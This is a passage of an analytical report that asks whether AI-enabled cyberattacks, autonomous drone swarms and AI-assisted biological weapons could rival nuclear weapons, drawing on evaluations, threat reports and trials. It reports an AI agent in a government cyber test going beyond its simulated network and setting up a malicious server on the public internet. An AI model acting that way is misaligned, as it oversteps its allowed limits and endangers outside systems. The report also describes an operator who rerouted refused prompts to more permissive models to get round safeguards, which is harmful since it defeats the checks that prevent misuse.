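Newer models are better still, and the recent progress seems to lie more in exploiting flaws than in finding them. In an Anthropic test using known crashes in an older version of Firefox, Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so the success rates would be lower in practice. In another test, all three models had success rates between 79 and 80 percent at finding new flaws, but Mythos 5.1 took complete control of the program on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5.

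An outside analysis of the earlier model had a similar result. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure exploit writing. It was less clear whether the model was much better at finding flaws, because companies had also started to spend far more on looking for them.

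A complete attack requires many steps in the right order. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out such attacks on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to take over by itself. One of them, an office network called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

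The other range, Cooling Tower, is closer to an attack on infrastructure. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network, but the later version completed the attack in three of ten attempts. AI can therefore sometimes get from an office network to industrial controls, a step at which many human attackers fail.

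But the ranges are easier than real networks. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, no one was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. A simulated plant also cannot show whether an attack would damage real pumps or turbines.

### AI in real intrusions

Anthropic also described hackers who used its models against real victims between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours. A Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products detected its programs and rewrite the programs until they went undetected. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment in one month.

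All of these hackers were after information or money. The closest any came to physical equipment was at an energy company, where criminals claimed they could control the current of car chargers in customers' homes. People still chose the targets, and none of the hackers used a Mythos model. Anthropic found that the methods were familiar and that the main change was in cost. For example, a single activist got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 target organisations.

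*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse over a year. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase. Only 6.5 percent of the accounts used AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, a step that an attack on a power company would normally require.

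Other countries are not far behind. Zhou claimed that Qihoo 360's tool had found 3,432 flaws, though the count does not show how many were serious. According to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*, he also said that leading Chinese models were 20 to 30 percent behind the best Western ones. Eugenio Benincasa, another researcher at ETH Zurich, told Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) that the company's abilities were maturing even if it overstated some of them. He also said that Chinese law requires researchers to report flaws to security agencies, which can use them for hacking.

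According to The Decoder, AISI found that models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI cautioned that these models might take longer to match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview.

### Whether more flaws mean more attacks

The number of known software flaws has risen sharply. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that reports of AI-discovered flaws were in single or double digits for most of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, then found more than 500 in open-source software, and Anthropic reports that Mythos has found thousands of serious ones. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May.

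Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws. If that share stays the same, doubling the number of known flaws will double the number exploited. But the share could fall, because writing an exploit is only one step in an attack. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Criminals also need a way to profit from the intrusion.

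Sceptics point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks, yet its launch did not cause a catastrophe. Epoch AI relayed this argument in June 2026 and replied that the comparison relied partly on an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better at writing exploits. Epoch AI expected a large increase in successful attacks if such abilities became widely available and companies did not patch their software much faster.

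### Weaknesses in cryptography

*Cryptography*, the mathematics that protects the internet, keeps messages secret and produces digital signatures, which let a computer check that an update really comes from its supplier. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography in use while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and said they posed no immediate threat to the public.

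Official warnings three days earlier had been harder to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices from the same day. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that the conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

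The companies have not named the affected methods, so outsiders cannot yet judge the danger. If the weaknesses allowed an attacker to forge signatures, computers might accept a harmful update as genuine. The result could resemble the CrowdStrike outage, except that the attacker would be trying to prolong it. The attacker would still need a way to deliver the update, and damaging a power grid would also require an understanding of its machinery.

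A mathematical weakness also takes longer to repair than an ordinary programming error, because every system that uses the method has to switch to another one. Messages already intercepted may become readable. The US standards agency NIST has published replacements designed to withstand quantum computers, and the new findings do not affect them. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Industrial equipment that is hard to update will probably take longer.

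The episode also illustrates why such a weapon is hard to use for coercion. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods. Even so, announcing that the weaknesses existed gave everyone a reason to replace the old cryptography. A state that revealed a similar discovery to threaten a rival would prompt the same response, though the threat might remain credible for the years a full replacement takes.

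### Whether AI overcomes the case against cyber weapons

Much of the case against comparing cyber and nuclear weapons predates these models. *The flawed analogy between nuclear and cyber deterrence* (Cirenza, 2016), an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that cyber weapons lack both the destructive power and the certainty of nuclear weapons. A nuclear missile depends mainly on the vehicle that carries it, whereas a cyber weapon depends on a weakness in the target. If an administrator fixes that weakness, the weapon may be useless the next day. Even if it gets through, it may do nothing or cause unintended damage.

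AI makes patching less of a problem for attackers. When an exploit took months of expert work, losing one to a patch was a serious loss. If the next one costs $2,000, an attacker can afford to lose many. A state could also use exploits for coercion by demonstrating one and keeping the others, as the United States did with its bombs at Bikini. But unlike the observers there, a rival that saw an exploit would learn something useful for its defence. It would know which software to examine, and could use its own AI to look for similar flaws.

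Attacking many targets might also make the overall effect more predictable, even though no single attack would be certain to cause a blackout. Suppose AI agents attack 100 power companies and each attack has a 30 percent chance of success, as on Cooling Tower. If the attacks are independent, the expected number of successes is 30, and the chance of fewer than 20 is about 1 percent.

However, the attacks would not be independent, because companies share equipment, software and warnings. A single patch can stop many attacks, and a warning from one target can alert the others. An attacker can reduce this risk by striking every target at once, but must first stay hidden in dozens of networks while preparing. The error that spoiled part of the 2016 attack on Kyiv might also have spoiled any other attack that used the same program.

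AI agents may also be hard to control. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes AISI tests in which models went beyond the simulated network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set up a malicious server on the public internet, and its attack failed only because the server used a non-standard port. AISI noticed the activity and stopped the tests. A government planning a limited attack would have reason to worry about agents that pick their own targets, especially after NotPetya.

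AI has done least to answer the objection that the effects of cyberattacks are reversible. Cheaper exploits help an attacker get in, but a six-hour blackout kills few people. To keep the power off for weeks, the attacker would need to work out how to break particular machines without a copy of the plant to practise on. A capable model could help with that engineering, and Cooling Tower suggests that models are improving at it. There is no public evidence that any model has physically damaged industrial equipment.

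Cirenza allowed that the comparison might hold one day if societies depended more heavily on vulnerable systems, only a few states could have the strongest weapons, and the effects of those weapons were assured. AI is making the second condition less likely by spreading the ability to write exploits to students and criminals.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages. They have the source code, can search it before release, and need to fix each flaw only once. According to Epoch AI, the security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks. There is also some evidence that careful checking leaves fewer flaws to find. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that other AI tools had already examined.

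Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until someone fixes it and users install the fix. The time during which they are exposed after its release is roughly:

exposure = time to install the patch − time to write an exploit

If a company takes 60 days to install a patch and attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, the company is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to an hour, the exposure rises to almost 60 days. Even faster AI could add at most another hour. Beyond that point, exposure depends mostly on how quickly the company installs patches.

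How quickly software gets patched varies greatly. Xiao and colleagues report that Microsoft's automatic update service typically gets a patch to 90 percent of enrolled computers in seven days, and that Mozilla has moved Firefox's smaller updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Updates to industrial control systems often have to wait for scheduled maintenance or the manufacturer's approval, because an update that stops a power station can be as disruptive as an attack. AI therefore helps defenders least in the systems where a successful attack could kill the most people.

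Infrastructure companies have other protections that do not depend on patching. They can keep control systems off the internet, install safety devices that software cannot override, store spare transformers, and train staff to run equipment by hand, as the Ukrainian engineers did in 2015. By the rough estimate above, shortening a nationwide blackout from four weeks to one would prevent about 77,000 deaths.

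## Large numbers of autonomous drones

Operators can usually reverse a cyberattack before many people die. Small armed drones kill people directly, but each one kills a few people at most and usually needs a pilot. An *autonomous* drone finds and attacks targets without further human input. Some researchers argue that autonomy would make small drones a weapon of mass destruction, because an attacker would not need a pilot for each one and could launch as many as it could afford.

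### The argument from numbers

The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) points out that a million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them. Piloted drones also need people, but fewer. If a flight takes 15 minutes and a pilot works for six hours without a break, each pilot can fly 24 drones, so a million drones would need almost 42,000 pilots. Autonomous drones would need no pilots, though people would still have to build, move and launch them.

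Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known advocate of this view. Russell (2022) recalls telling diplomats in Geneva in 2015 that autonomous weapons would become cheap, selective and scalable weapons of mass destruction. In his speculative scenario, a shipping container holds a million tiny drones, which can all attack at once because none needs a supervisor. He later helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which such drones kill politicians and students. When he presented his case that year, the Russian ambassador objected that these weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

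The container scenario depends on drones a few centimetres wide. *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (Russell, 2022) acknowledged that a fully autonomous drone still had to be about 50 centimetres across to carry its computer and battery, and that smaller ones would need special low-power chips. Software is less of an obstacle. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points out that the image-recognition models used by Ukraine's armed forces run on modest hardware and are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. Limits on frontier models or the most powerful chips would therefore do little to stop this kind of weapon.

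Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drones and terrorism, reached a narrower conclusion than Russell, counting armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction but not swarms whose targets a person chooses. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, Kallenborn (2020) found that governments treat weapons of mass destruction differently from others because these weapons can kill very large numbers of people, cannot spare civilians, and work by unusual means such as disease or radiation. Drones kill with ordinary explosives and bullets, but a large enough armed swarm could exceed any threshold for deaths. If it also chose its own targets, it would endanger civilians, because software cannot reliably tell a farmer with a rifle from a soldier.

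Enough drones would exceed any threshold, but this proves little by itself, since enough artillery shells would too. It is harder to say whether one attacker could use enough drones in a single operation.

Such an attack might not require a *swarm*, which in the strict sense is a group of drones that coordinate by communicating with one another. Kallenborn calls large numbers of drones without such communication "drones en masse". If 1,000 drones each picked one of 1,000 targets at random, they would pick about 630 different targets. With perfect coordination they would pick all 1,000, which is only about 1.6 times as many, and the defender could try to disrupt their communications. Coordination helps more against a defended target, where some drones can act as decoys while others attack.

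### What 100,000 deaths would cost

The cost of the drones is:

cost = deaths × drones per death × price per drone

Choussat (2026), a researcher at the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, writes that 75 percent of some types of drone never reach their targets. If one drone in four gets through and 40 percent of those kill one person each, an attacker needs ten drones per death, or a million for 100,000 deaths. At $500 each, roughly the price of a guided FPV drone in Ukraine, a million drones would cost $500 million.

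The war in Ukraine suggests that ten drones per death is optimistic. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* puts Ukraine's production of FPV drones in 2026 at 8 to 9 million. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian outlet, projects 390,000 Russian casualties for the year, including 260,000 deaths, and attributes up to 90 percent of Russian casualties to FPV drones. These figures imply about 36 drones per death.

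Other Ukrainian figures give a much worse rate. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, attributes only 60 percent of Russian losses to FPV drones. Ukraine's commander-in-chief estimated that about 110,000 of 416,550 Russian casualties in 2025 were deaths, a much lower share than in the projection for 2026. Based on these two shares, Ukraine would have made about 140 drones for each death.

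| Drones per death | Drones for 100,000 deaths | Cost at $500 each | Cost at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300,000 | $150 million | $1.5 billion |
| 10 | 1 million | $500 million | $5 billion |
| 36 | 3.6 million | $1.8 billion | $18 billion |
| 140 | 14 million | $7 billion | $70 billion |

The higher price covers drones that can search for people by themselves, which Choussat expects to cost thousands of dollars at first. The Ukrainian rates are also an imperfect guide to an attack on a city, because many of the drones hit vehicles or were still in storage, and soldiers at the front expect drones and take cover. Civilians caught by surprise would be easier targets, at least at the start.

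The atomic bomb was expensive mainly for the first country to build it. The American wartime project cost well over $30 billion in today's money, but its factories could keep making bombs. The recent refurbishment of the American B61 bomb cost roughly $20 million per weapon. For a state that already has a nuclear industry, a nuclear weapon is a far cheaper way to kill 100,000 people than drones are. For an attacker starting with neither, drones would be cheaper if each death took closer to ten drones than to 140.

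Delivering the drones would take much more effort than delivering an atomic bomb. If each drone weighed two kilograms, a million would weigh 2,000 tons, close to the 2,100 tons of conventional bombs that the Strategic Bombing Survey estimated would match Hiroshima. Small drones can fly for only about 15 to 30 minutes, so the attacker would first have to bring them close to the city. To launch a million within an hour from 1,000 sites, each site would have to launch one every 3.6 seconds. Russell's tiny drones would reduce the weight but not the number of launches.

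### What the war in Ukraine has shown

Production is no longer a serious obstacle for a large state. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky put Ukraine's output at 10 million drones a year and set a target of 20 million. At its 2026 rate, Ukraine makes a million FPV drones about every six weeks. Russia probably makes more, since *Ukrainian defense minister sets goals for 2027* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukraine aims to overtake Russia in FPV drones in 2027.

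Both countries make far fewer long-range drones, which can reach a distant city without a launch site nearby. Russia launched about 55,000 one-way attack drones in 2025, five times as many as in 2024, according to Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine*. *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence believes Russia ordered more than 100,000 for 2026. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) puts Ukraine's output at about 300 a day.

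Drones cause 70 to 80 percent of the deaths and injuries on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to a Latvian intelligence estimate reported in AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). They may also make injuries deadlier. According to ArmyInform's *Russia loses more than it mobilizes* (2026), the share of Russian casualties who died rose to 56 percent by late 2025, probably because drones make it harder to evacuate the wounded. ArmyInform belongs to Ukraine's defence ministry, and its figure is about twice the share implied by the commander-in-chief's estimate.

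Russia's long-range drones have killed far fewer people per drone, although each carries a much larger warhead than an FPV drone. The United Nations verified about 2,500 civilian deaths in Ukraine in 2025 from all weapons. Even if the 55,000 drones had caused all of those deaths, Russia would have launched 22 drones per death. Russia aimed many of them at power stations and military sites, so this ratio does not measure what they could do against crowds. But it shows that launching tens of thousands of drones at a defended country does not necessarily kill tens of thousands of people.

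In the most striking surprise attack, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine struck Russian bomber bases with only 117 drones, which it had smuggled deep into Russia on trucks. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and half of those destroyed. The operation showed that an attacker can get around the short range of small drones. But it took about a year and a half to prepare, and Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot. An attack with a million drones would be more than 8,000 times as large.

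True swarms have been smaller still. According to Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones*, Israel was the first country to use one in combat, in May 2021. In 2017 the Pentagon announced a test of 103 small unarmed drones, and a Chinese company has flown 119 fixed-wing drones together. In 2025 the Ukrainian company Swarmer had software in combat that typically coordinated just three drones. The Russian swarm that freelancers developed with Claude seems to have flown only in simulation. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reported in October that Britain and Ukraine were still working to develop AI swarms.

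Light shows involve far more drones. Kallenborn wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. A Chinese show in October 2025 used almost 16,000. But a central computer controls these drones along pre-planned routes, in good weather and with nobody shooting at them. The shows are good evidence that one operator can launch thousands of drones, but not that the drones could find people in a city.

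### Whether defences would work

In December 2017, Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, criticised the film *Slaughterbots* for relying on four doubtful assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep such weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could mount large coordinated attacks (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018).

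Nine years later, Scharre's doubts about production look weakest. Governments make small armed drones by the million, although for use against armies, and much of the technology is commercial. His doubts about terrorists have held up better. *Swarming Terror* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022) judged that terrorists could easily obtain many drones but would face considerable challenges in using them together. The best-known early attack by a non-state group, on Russian bases in Syria in January 2018, involved 13 drones. Scharre took attacks of that size seriously, and noted in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) that several non-state groups had just launched saturation attacks.

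Defenders have many more options against drones than against a nuclear weapon. Kallenborn cites a count of 537 systems on the market for stopping aerial drones, and even nets and ordinary guns can stop some drones. Jamming, the most important defence in Ukraine so far, would be of little use against drones that need neither a pilot nor satellite navigation.

Interceptor drones do not depend on jamming, but they can cost more than their targets. Powers puts the price of a Ukrainian interceptor at under $2,000. That is far less than the price of a long-range drone, which costs tens of thousands of dollars, but up to four times the price of an FPV drone. At that price, one interceptor for each of a million drones would cost about $2 billion, and the interceptors would have to be in the right places. Attackers also adapt. Ukraine reported shooting down 3,500 drones in May 2026, and *Russia to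 Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reported that Russia was switching to faster, jet-powered models.

High-powered microwaves can disable the electronics of many drones at once. Choussat argues that once drones had spread through a city, buildings would shield them from microwaves, and that nets can protect a street but not everyone who lives there. This is a reasonable objection to relying on any one defence. But destroying only some of the drones can still be a useful defence, unlike with atomic bombs, because each drone that gets through kills at most a few people.

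Russell thinks that an attacker could make up for unreliable drones with numbers. He considers a weapon that works 80 percent of the time good enough, because the attacker can send three instead of one. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the three works is:

1 − 0.2^3 = 99.2 percent

Drones that run the same software will often fail for the same reason. If smoke or a simple disguise fools one drone's camera, it will probably fool the others. An attacker could mix several kinds of drone and software, but would then have to develop and test all of them.

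Small drones also have to find a way into a house to kill the people inside, while an atomic bomb destroys the house with them in it. Choussat replies that drones have been able to navigate indoors since at least 2022, and that an attacker who does not care whom they kill can use much simpler software than an army needs. He also imagines drones trapping survivors in their homes for weeks without food or medical help. Those deaths would count towards the test of scale. However, the scenario depends on the drones' batteries lasting and on soldiers failing to clear even a few safe routes, and no one has tested either assumption in a city.

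Wind, rain and snow can also ground small drones or blind their cameras. This matters less for a surprise attack, because the attacker can wait for good weather. It is a bigger problem for a state that wants drones for retaliation, since it cannot choose when it will need them.

### Selective killing and hidden attackers

Autonomous drones could kill more selectively than an atomic bomb. Russell warns that a swarm could kill all the males aged 12 to 60 in a city, or everyone of one ethnic or religious group, and leave the buildings intact. Kallenborn also thinks that autonomous swarms could appeal to governments bent on genocide. This is consistent with his view that software cannot tell soldiers from civilians, because it is much easier to estimate a person's age or sex from camera images than to determine whether they are a combatant. The software would make many mistakes, but these would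 matter little to a government willing to murder on this scale.

An attacker can also choose how many people to kill. Russell fears that a conflict could grow from ten deaths to a thousand and then to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line, whereas any use of a nuclear weapon would cross one. Leaders who would never order a nuclear attack might therefore approve a series of drone attacks, each slightly larger than the last.

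It may also be hard to establish who is responsible for an attack. *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), a podcast by the Future of Life Institute, which funded *Slaughterbots*, discusses this problem. A few drones made from commercial parts could come from almost anyone, and with no pilot there is no radio link to trace. The source of a very large attack would be harder to hide, because few states could build and move a million drones, and the defenders would recover thousands of them to examine. Anonymity is also useless for coercion, because a victim cannot give in to a threat without knowing who is making it.

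### How drones measure up to the four tests

Drones come closest to passing the test of *scale*. In about five months, a country like Ukraine already makes enough drones to kill 100,000 people at any rate in the table except the worst. An attack would still need software that can find people in a city without a pilot and a way to launch the drones as one operation. The software seems the easier of the two, at least for an attacker willing to kill indiscriminately.

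Large numbers of autonomous drones fail the test of *certainty*. The effect of a large attack would depend on the weather, the defences and how quickly people took shelter. Nobody has carried out such an attack, so the size of these effects is unknown. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces told The Economist that at their peak they had killed or disabled nearly 400 Russian soldiers a day, according to the Kyiv Independent. At that pace, 100,000 casualties would take about 250 days, far longer than the few hours the test allows. An autonomous attack would be faster, but a defender with warning would have interceptors and shelters ready.

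Experts disagree about whether swarms would be useful for coercion. Kallenborn expects them to be a poor deterrent because a deterrent has to be reliable and there are so many defences against swarms. Choussat thinks they could appeal to weak states as a deterrent because they are easier to control than a contagious disease and could threaten a whole city more credibly than chemical weapons. A state could demonstrate a swarm publicly without using it up, though observers would learn something about how to stop it. The threat would probably work best against a neighbour with weak air defences. A nuclear power could respond with a far more reliable threat.

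Drones also fail the test of *decisive advantage*, at least as weapons against cities. Killing an opponent's civilians would not stop it from launching nuclear missiles in return, and Choussat himself expects autonomous drones to change little between nuclear-armed states. In conventional war, both sides can usually get drones. The Latvian intelligence report concluded that drones had made the fighting in Ukraine more dynamic but had reduced either side's chances of a strategic breakthrough.

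## Biological and chemical weapons designed with AI

Of the weapons that AI might help to make, a contagious pathogen comes nearest to nuclear weapons in possible deaths, because it multiplies after its release. A very small amount could in principle kill millions, whereas an attacker who wants drones to kill twice as many people needs roughly twice as many drones. The natural influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, hundreds of times as many as the atomic bomb killed at Hiroshima, and a deliberate pandemic could be as deadly.

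Poisonous chemicals do not multiply, so an attacker has to deliver a dose to every victim. In the First World War, armies used more than 100,000 tons of poison gas and killed about 90,000 soldiers, fewer than a single attack must kill to meet the test of scale. Nerve agents, invented later, are far more poisonous, but the one that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released in the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed only about a dozen people. Toxins and some diseases, such as anthrax, have the same limit because they do not normally spread from person to person.

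### How an outbreak multiplies

The growth of an outbreak depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. After n rounds of infection, the total is:

total infections = first infections × (R^(n+1) − 1) / (R − 1)

Suppose an attack infects 100 people, each infected person infects two more after five days, and one in 100 dies. After 16 rounds, or 80 days, about 13 million people would have caught the disease, and about 131,000 of them would die. An attacker who infected 10,000 people at the start would reach the same total only about 33 days sooner. These figures are invented, and a real outbreak would slow down as people became immune.

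The result is also very hard to predict. If quarantine, masks or existing immunity kept R at 0.9, the outbreak would die out after about 1,000 infections and ten deaths. The attacker chooses the size of the release, but the death toll depends much more on the pathogen and on how people and governments respond.

### From an idea to a release

To make and use a biological or chemical weapon, someone has to choose an agent, design or adapt it, acquire the materials, produce enough of it and release it. The first two steps are mostly information problems. AI can search the scientific literature, compare options and propose new designs, but someone still has to make and test a design to find out whether it works.

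The later steps are mostly physical, so AI can give advice on them, but a person or a robot has to do the work. Acquisition depends on suppliers, some of whom check their customers and screen orders for dangerous DNA. Production requires a laboratory and people with *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that is learned from experience and hard to write down, such as noticing that cells look unhealthy. Release depends on whether the agent remains effective outside the laboratory, which is hard to establish without trials.

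### What AI has designed so far

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with AI software that an American company used to look for new medicines. The software normally avoided molecules it predicted would be toxic. When the researchers had it favour them instead, it generated about 40,000 in under six hours. Some were known nerve agents, and others were new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity. The researchers did not make any of them, so it is unclear how many would have been stable, practical to produce or as poisonous as predicted. Armies already had very deadly nerve agents, and more candidates would not have made them easier to deliver.

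Chemistry had civilian and military uses long before AI. *The weaponization of artificial intelligence* (Dresp-Langley, 2023) gives the example of Fritz Haber, who organised the first chlorine attack at Ypres in 1915. Haber had earlier worked out how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which led to artificial fertiliser.

In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported the first working viruses designed by AI. They used *genome language models*, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, to write complete virus genomes. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria, and the training data excluded viruses that infect people, animals or plants. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses, some of which outgrew the natural virus used as a template.

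A bacteriophage is an unusually easy case, however. The template's genome has only about 5,400 letters, and researchers can safely test hundreds of versions on bacteria. Nobody could run similar tests of how easily a new virus would spread between people. As with the codes that simulate nuclear weapons, predictions are most trustworthy for designs close to those already tested.

### How much AI helps novices

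By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory problems in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. It was less clear whether an untrained person could use such answers.

AI greatly improves novices' performance on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty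 getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

Laboratory results have been much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far, held in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use AI models without the usual safety filters. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

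AI did help with parts of the work, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In one task, 69 percent of the AI group kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But the models often suggested the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching.

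Too few people finished to rule out a substantial benefit from AI. Experts had forecast success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. The true effect of AI could plausibly be anywhere from cutting the completion rate to a quarter to raising it to 2.6 times. The organisers also made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker by supplying a laboratory and materials and simplifying some of the tasks.

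Other trials show a similar gap between work on paper and work in a laboratory, according to a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

| Participants | Type of work | Effect of adding AI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 teams, 2024 | Attack plans on paper | No significant effect |
| Trial of Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Attack plans on paper | Scores 2.53 times as high |
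| 8 people, 2025 | Laboratory | No evidence of a benefit |
| 10 people, 2025 | Laboratory | Some advantage, but too few people to be sure |
| 57 novices, 2026 | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| 153 novices, 2026 | Laboratory | No significant effect on finishing |

The models have also improved since these laboratory trials. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent on a virology test where experts average 22 percent. Better answers might not have helped the novices in Massachusetts, though, since those who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

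### How much AI helps experts

A trained biologist already has laboratory skills and can recognise bad advice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, suggests that AI mainly helps specialists work faster and more broadly, while experts in neighbouring fields can use it to fill gaps in their knowledge.

In 2026, Anthropic ran a test using a defensive problem. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. With the help of Mythos 5, two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, but the graders could not reliably tell their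 plans from the others. With so few teams, the ranking could easily be due to chance. The time saved is more convincing evidence, although it is only the graders' estimate.

Five teams used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. The model helped least with acquiring and producing the agent. In a similar exercise, chemists with the model did better than those with only the internet, but the model could not solve the problems of producing a weapon on a large scale.

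Experts also rated how much Mythos 5.1 had helped them, on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating among biologists was 2, which meant the model saved them significant time, while one chemist gave it 0. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten and doses that the model had guessed. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others left them in their work. No expert has yet rated an Anthropic model as equal to a world-leading specialist.

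The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the non-profit SecureBio, describes similar results for an OpenAI model. The model gave experts meaningful help on sensitive tasks, but limits in its judgement made human input necessary. These exercises all took place on paper or on a computer. There seems to be no published controlled trial of how much AI helps trained biologists in a laboratory, although trained biologists are more likely than novices to be able to make a weapon.

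### Five cases from biology

The Anthropic threat report that described the weapons groups using Claude also includes five cases from biology. In May 2026, the company's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for *gain-of-function* research on the chikungunya virus. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Their request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The operator then reprogrammed the platform, using code written largely by Claude, so that prompts Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

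Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on newer models limited the researcher to two older ones, and Anthropic judged their help to be mostly clerical. However, the research group probably had samples of the virus.

In the third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. Claude did not refuse, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

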